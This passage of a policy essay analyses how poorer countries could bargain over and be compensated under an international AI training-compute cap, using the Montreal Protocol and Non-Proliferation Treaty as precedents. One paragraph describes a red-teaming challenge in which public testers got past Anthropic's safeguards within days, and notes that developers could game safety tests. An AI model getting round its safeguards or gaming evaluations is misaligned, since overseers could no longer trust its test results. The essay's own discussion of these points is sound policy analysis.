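*What the India AI summit taught us* (Latif, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in February for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build AI capacity. That is less than 50 cents per person in low- and middle-income countries. Promises of support are worth less when the country making them isn't trusted. If a government thinks there is a 30% chance that $10 billion in promised support will arrive, it should treat the offer as worth $3 billion. Frontier states that openly aim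 to keep their lead would therefore have to promise more or pay sooner.

The treaty's duration is also worth bargaining over. Finke recommends that limits last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when they could be relaxed. A poorer country should want a vote in that organisation, so that it has a say in how long an overly strict cap lasts. It shouldn't just trust that the limits will end, because none of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specifies conditions for ending the treaty itself, and most only explain how a single member can leave.

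Countries with little to offer alone could bargain as a group. If dozens of them agreed to admit inspectors only on shared terms, the frontier states would find it much harder to close off every place where a forbidden training run might happen. The countries with the most data centres would be the most valuable members of such a group, but they would also get the best offers to leave it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both did well negotiating their 2025 chip agreements with Washington on their own.

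## Could exemptions, shared access or payments offset the losses?

Even a country that bargains well has to ask for something that makes up for its losses under the cap. Giving poorer countries a higher limit would undo the cap for everyone, so compensation has to take another form.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that frontier states could share: the resources for building AI (such as computing power, data and skilled people), access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. It also describes three motives for sharing. Some supporters want faster growth in poorer countries, others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI themselves, and frontier states may want allies, customers or signatures on a safety agreement. The motive probably affects how long the sharing lasts, since a government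 that shares AI to win allies can stop when the alliance ends.

Dennis and colleagues don't assume a cap, and a cap would ease some of their worries. They fear that spreading computing power could help someone build a dangerous model or make countries race harder. If inspectors can enforce a cap, recipients would mostly use extra chips to run existing models and train small ones. Dennis and colleagues also worry that taking chips from leading developers would delay discoveries, but a strict cap would already have stopped those developers' largest training runs. Sharing may therefore be easier under a cap, though criminals could still misuse existing models.

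### Exemptions for scientific models

The medical exemption in the draft by Scher and colleagues could take two forms. The treaty's technical body could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under its supervision, or it could presume approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some scientific models are already large enough to need the first form. EvolutionaryScale reported using about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, a 2024 protein-design model.

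An exemption costs frontier states almost nothing, because the developer pays for the training. For the same reason, it may do little for the poorest patients, whose diseases would be no more profitable to treat. Donors could change that with an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product at an agreed price if someone develops it. Dennis and colleagues suggest such commitments for AI tools that serve poorer countries.

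The exemption could also weaken the cap if developers trained general-purpose models and called them medical. Inspectors would see the code and data, so they could easily recognise a model trained only on protein sequences. A medical assistant that reads journals, plans experiments and talks to patients would be much harder to distinguish from a general-purpose model, and a district without doctors would want this kind most.

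Relaxing the rules for biology would also be risky, because a model that helps design medicines might help design pathogens. President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. A medical exemption would instead give some of these models looser rules than other models. An exemption for self-driving cars looks safer, but it would do little for people who lack a doctor.

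### Existing models and the chips to run them

Under a 10²⁴ cap, it would be nearly six years before a newcomer could legally train a model as good as the best closed ones, or longer if the treaty slowed research. Access to those closed models is therefore probably the most valuable thing frontier states could share without training anything new. It would partly make up for a country's lost chance to catch up, but not for the models that the cap kept everyone from building.

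Price is one obstacle. In January 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues put at 20% or more of average income in low-income countries. Businesses that built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet paid $18 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens, about 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. The price of a given level of capability has been falling, but Dennis and colleagues think further falls may depend on competition. A strict cap would weaken competition by preventing newcomers from matching the leaders' old models.

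Developers could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, although some customers elsewhere would pretend to live there. A treaty could make these lower prices a condition of selling closed models trained above the cap. Developers would then bear the cost, which seems fair, since the treaty would protect those models from new competitors.

Countries also need chips to run models. Dennis and colleagues suggest an international pool of computing power, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, or subsidies for renting it. A cap would free some chips from training, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also let its council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile enough to break the treaty quickly. The limit is supposed to leave room for "modest expansion". If demand for chips to run models grew faster than that, prices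 would rise and the poorest users would probably be the first to lose access. A poorer country negotiating over such a treaty should care about the production limit as well as the training cap.

Chips alone won't create a local AI industry. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. A strict cap might persuade a few more to stay, since moving abroad would no longer let them work on much larger models, but they could still earn more abroad.

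### Jointly trained models

Of these measures, only a joint laboratory could supply the general-purpose models a cap forbids. Bilge proposes a laboratory that would train above the limit on behalf of all its members, as do Miotti and Wasil. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's laboratory would also research how to make AI safe.

The cost would be manageable if enough countries shared it. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that leading developers may spend up to $1 billion on computing power for a single training run by 2027. A hundred countries could cover that with $10 million each, and if they paid according to income, the poorest would owe very little. Members would have to agree at the founding who could use the results. If they got access in proportion to what they paid, the laboratory would reproduce the inequality it was meant to reduce.

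The laboratory would help most if the cap were too strict. If the cap were at or above the danger level, the laboratory might train the kind of model that the treaty was meant to prevent. Careful staff and the absence of competitors would lower that risk, but Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. They would allow a joint project only as part of lifting the restrictions.

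Finke also objects on political grounds that the laboratory would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and, if it succeeded, could become powerful relative to any single member. Poorer members would want votes on what it trained and a copy of the finished model outside the host country, but each extra copy would be another target for thieves.

### Money for diffusion and lost income

In the earlier example, a three-year delay cost each person in a poor country $225. Compensating a billion such people would cost $225 billion. If 1.2 billion people in rich countries earned $60,000 a year each, this would be about 0.3% of their combined annual income, or 0.1% a year for three years. The burden is small because the loss is measured in dollars and the recipients earn so little.

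Rich countries have a poor record with promises of this size. The United Nations asks them to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that in 2023. The AI programmes that Dennis and colleagues describe are far smaller. One American-led partnership pledged $100 million, which would be ten cents for each of the billion people in the example. Donors could also relabel aid they would have given anyway as compensation.

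Payments could be funded from AI companies' profits. The Windfall Clause would have companies promise to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. Another proposal would have a public fund buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Both would tend to pay least when a cap was too strict, because the cap would have prevented the profits, though owners of old closed models might still do well. Fixed contributions based on national income would be more reliable.

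Dennis and colleagues recommend spending on digital infrastructure now, because it is useful whatever happens to AI and adds little risk. It would let people benefit from existing models, but it might also increase a country's losses from the cap. In the earlier example, a cap that delays a model from year 2 to year 5 doesn't affect a country that has no electricity until year 6. If aid gets its power lines built by year 4, its people start using the model in year 5, a year earlier than they would have without the aid. But they could have started in year 4 without the cap, so they now have a reason to object to the cap.

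Money can't buy a medicine that nobody has invented, though it can save other people. The earlier example of a delayed medicine had an expected loss of 30,000 lives. If bed nets and vaccinations saved one life for every $5,000, an optimistic but not absurd figure, $150 million would save as many. That might satisfy someone who cares only about total deaths, but not a patient with sleeping sickness who would still be waiting for the medicine.

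### What the draft treaties offer

Scher and colleagues propose offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join, and using economic sanctions if those incentives fail. Preserving the benefits of AI is a goal in the preamble of their draft treaty, but the articles on training and chips don't require anyone to provide those benefits. Members mainly get permission to keep buying chips, which most countries could do before the treaty.

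Dennis and colleagues describe a similar tactic as coercion. A frontier state could restrict trade that would otherwise have gone ahead, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. Scher and colleagues have a different purpose, which is to stop unmonitored chips from defeating the cap. But a government that had to sign to keep its chip supply might not see much difference.

They also mention tougher measures, if needed, against countries that stay out. Members could stop these countries from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. A ban on renting would make some sense if inspectors couldn't tell what a foreign customer was training. Cutting off access to old models would take tools away from clinics and schools without preventing any training, so its only purpose would be to put pressure on those countries.

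Scholefield and colleagues review gentler incentives, including joint research and shared technology. They also describe a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify countries' compliance with safety standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues support the plan with evidence that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. That evidence may explain why treaties succeed, but it doesn't show that they are fair to countries that depend on the trade.

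### The Montreal Protocol

The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under Article 5, developing countries could delay their obligations by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. Article 4 restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 1990, members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. China and India pressed for such help before joining in 1991 and 1992 respectively.

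Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into the fund since 1991. Unlike a council of two, the committee that runs it has seven developing and seven developed countries as members. The treaty has phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it controls. According to a 2022 UN-backed scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. No country has withdrawn from the treaty, according to Finke.

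The treaty had an advantage that a compute cap lacks, because chemists found substitutes for the chemicals used in refrigerators and foam. Developing countries could give up the old chemicals and keep the products, and some manufacturers profited from selling the replacements. Several of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and members agreed in 2016 to cut them too. A refrigerant can cool food without destroying ozone, but the capabilities that make an AI model useful may also make it dangerous. The nearest things to substitutes are specialised models and smaller models trained by better methods, but the MIRI draft would also restrict research on those methods.

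The cost of complying was also easier to measure, because a refrigerator manufacturer could show the fund what new equipment cost. A health ministry can't show how much it lost by not having a model that nobody has trained, and frontier states would have a strong incentive to argue that the model would have helped little. A compute-cap fund would probably have to pay by a fixed formula, such as a sum per person that rose with each year the cap stayed in force.

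The ten-year delay wouldn't work for training limits, because one dangerous run could be enough to cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for moving chips into monitored facilities, and a longer delay would be safe only for very small clusters. At the speed they assume, even a university cluster of 64 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. Poorer countries would therefore need help with the cost of monitoring more than they would need extra time.

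### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear technology if they agreed never to acquire the weapons. Article IV calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right" and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for developing regions. Scher and colleagues model their preamble on this treaty's, which says the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all members.

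Poorer members have received some of what the treaty promised. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps them in areas such as radiotherapy, crop breeding and managing water supplies. However, it relies on voluntary contributions for much of this work, and developing countries have long asked for more dependable funding.

They complain more bitterly about export controls. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed among themselves what to sell and on what terms. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement have repeatedly argued at review conferences that such controls go beyond the treaty and obstruct their rights under Article IV. In 2008, the group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had never signed the treaty. This gave a country that had built nuclear weapons much the same access to civilian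 technology as countries that had given them up. Dennis and colleagues cite the treaty as a case in which reasonable safety restrictions created lasting inequality.

Suppliers had good reason to be careful, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. The treaty is unclear about how far the right to peaceful technology extends, and Iran and Western governments have argued about this for more than twenty years. An AI treaty that promised "peaceful AI" without specifying which models and chips it covered would invite the same dispute.

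A promise can also become worthless without anyone breaking it. Article V offered non-nuclear countries cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals and mining, but the technique proved too dirty and impractical. A promise to share the benefits of future AI models would also be worthless if the cap prevented anyone from building them.

The comparison with AI is even weaker when it comes to what countries gave up. Most members of the nuclear treaty had never wanted nuclear weapons, and they could keep nuclear power because inspectors can track the fuel in a reactor that supplies a city with electricity. An overly strict compute cap would take away something people want that could do no great harm. Countries asking for compensation would therefore have a stronger case than most treaty members did.

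### Promises that suppliers can withdraw

Suppliers can take some benefits back much more easily than others, and those are often the safest ones to share.

| What a country receives | How a supplier could take it back | If the shared technology proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | no practical way | nobody can recall every copy |
| Chips in its own data centre | refuse replacements | inspectors can shut down the site |
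| Rented computing power | end the contract | the provider can stop the work |
| A closed model used over the internet | block the country's users | the developer can switch it off |
| Money | withhold the next payment | little danger |

Dennis and colleagues list providers' ability to adjust or withdraw rented computing power as one of its advantages. This is also the main drawback for a country that depends on it. They warn that a frontier state could wait until another country's public services relied on its AI, then threaten to cut off access unless the government changed some unrelated policy.

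Access to closed models already depends on where people live. In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela and three other countries, and Anthropic also left out Libya and Myanmar. American chip policy can also change quickly. Washington dropped the diffusion rule within months, which helped many countries but also showed how little they could rely on the terms.

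Companies' promises have been no more reliable. OpenAI once limited its investors' returns, and any excess was to go to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues noted reports that OpenAI planned to abandon this structure to attract investment, and it did so in 2025.

Losing a service can cost more than never having had it, because a hospital may have let go of the staff who once did the work. Suppose a service is worth b in each year that it runs, and losing it suddenly would cost w. Ignoring later years, accepting it is worthwhile only if:

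yearly chance of withdrawal < b / (b + w)

If the service is worth $100 million a year and losing it would cost $600 million, the country should accept only if the chance of withdrawal is below about 14% a year. It could reduce that loss by keeping an open-weight model ready as a backup. This would be easier under a strict cap than today, since open models would become outdated no faster than closed ones.

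A treaty could make frontier states' promises more credible by linking them to those states' interests. For example, it could let a country stop admitting inspectors if it lost its promised access. This would give poorer countries leverage, but a commercial dispute could then halt inspections and endanger everyone. It would be safer for frontier states to pay several years' money in advance into a fund they couldn't control alone. They could also agree to publish the weights of older models that testers had judged harmless.

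### Raising or ending the cap

Even generous compensation would leave people waiting for the models that an overly strict cap forbids. The most direct remedy is to raise the cap once there is good reason to think it was too low. Finke calls the event that triggers an increase a "relaxation condition". He judges these conditions partly by whether they show that the risk has really fallen (accuracy) and whether everyone can tell that they have been met (verifiability). The last column of the table is an inference about a cap that was set too low.

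| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Effect on an overly strict cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | low | high | ends the loss on a known date |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | low | frees only the country that leaves |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | high | could end the loss early, but one incident could prolong it |
| Global AI development project | medium | high | prolongs the loss until countries agree on the project |
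| Progress in safety and preparedness | high | medium | ends the loss when the evidence arrives, at no known date |
| Conditions that a new body sets later | not graded | not graded | depends on who controls the body |

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions mostly on the basis of progress in safety. Researchers would first need a record, over several years, of solving problems in controlling AI, and experts would have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also require strong controls on misuse and a joint, monitored development project. These conditions are sensible for building superintelligence but far too demanding for a small increase in the cap that might only allow a better medical adviser, so a treaty should probably set easier conditions for small increases than for ending the cap.

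It is hard to write a test that developers can't pass by luck or by gaming it. Finke describes one in which people try to make a model produce harmful answers. In 3,000 hours of attempts on Anthropic's system, no tester got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. When Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that treated the first result as sufficient would have relaxed the cap too early.

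Finke expects some companies to work towards meeting the condition whether or not AI has become safer, and others to try to keep the restrictions in place after they are no longer needed. A company that owned one of the best closed models from before the treaty would have an obvious reason to keep the restrictions. Its engineers' advice would also be hard to ignore, because they would know more about the remaining dangers than almost anyone else.

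Finke recommends a fixed period of five years. If members couldn't agree by then on the new organisation's conditions for relaxing the cap, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The next table shows how much a five-year limit would save the poor country in the earlier example, where each year of delay costs $75 per person.

| Cap set 100 times too low | Years too strict, no time limit | Loss per head | Loss per head with a five-year limit |
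|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 4.2 | $315 | $315 |
| Algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year | 11.4 | $850 | $375 |
| Regulators cancel out all algorithmic progress for 20 years | 20 | $1,500 | $375 |

A time limit therefore matters most when the treaty also slows research or keeps lowering the cap. A time limit reduces the loss even if governments never discover how wrong they were. But if the cap was right, or already too high, the time limit would end it while the danger remained. Governments can also let a useful agreement lapse because they have fallen out. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, by five years. Russia then suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired.

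Whether a cap continues or ends by default matters as much as the date. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the limit stays in place until the United States and China agree to change it. Under Finke's plan, the agreement ends unless its members extend it, so one member's refusal could end a cap that everyone else still needed. Countries should prefer Finke's default if they mainly fear poverty and Scher and colleagues' if they mainly fear catastrophe.

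Governments could also raise the cap by a fixed proportion each year. If algorithms improve by a factor of *a* and the cap rises by a factor of *b*, the time until it stops being too strict is:

years = ln(L₀ / K) / ln(a × b)

The risk of raising the cap automatically depends on how far too low it was set. If the cap starts 100 times too low and research restrictions hold *a* to 1.5, doubling it every year would shorten the wait from 11.4 years to 4.2. But if the cap starts only ten times too low, the same schedule would take it past the danger level in about two years.

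A safer schedule would make each increase depend on tests of a model trained at the new level. A joint laboratory could train that model and let independent evaluators examine it for several months before anyone else could train at that scale. The first model might still be dangerous, so the steps would have to be small, perhaps a doubling at a time. Countries waiting for better models would at least know what evidence would allow the next increase. They should also ask for seats among the evaluators, because owners of old models and governments that want to keep their lead would both have reasons to delay increases by looking for more problems.
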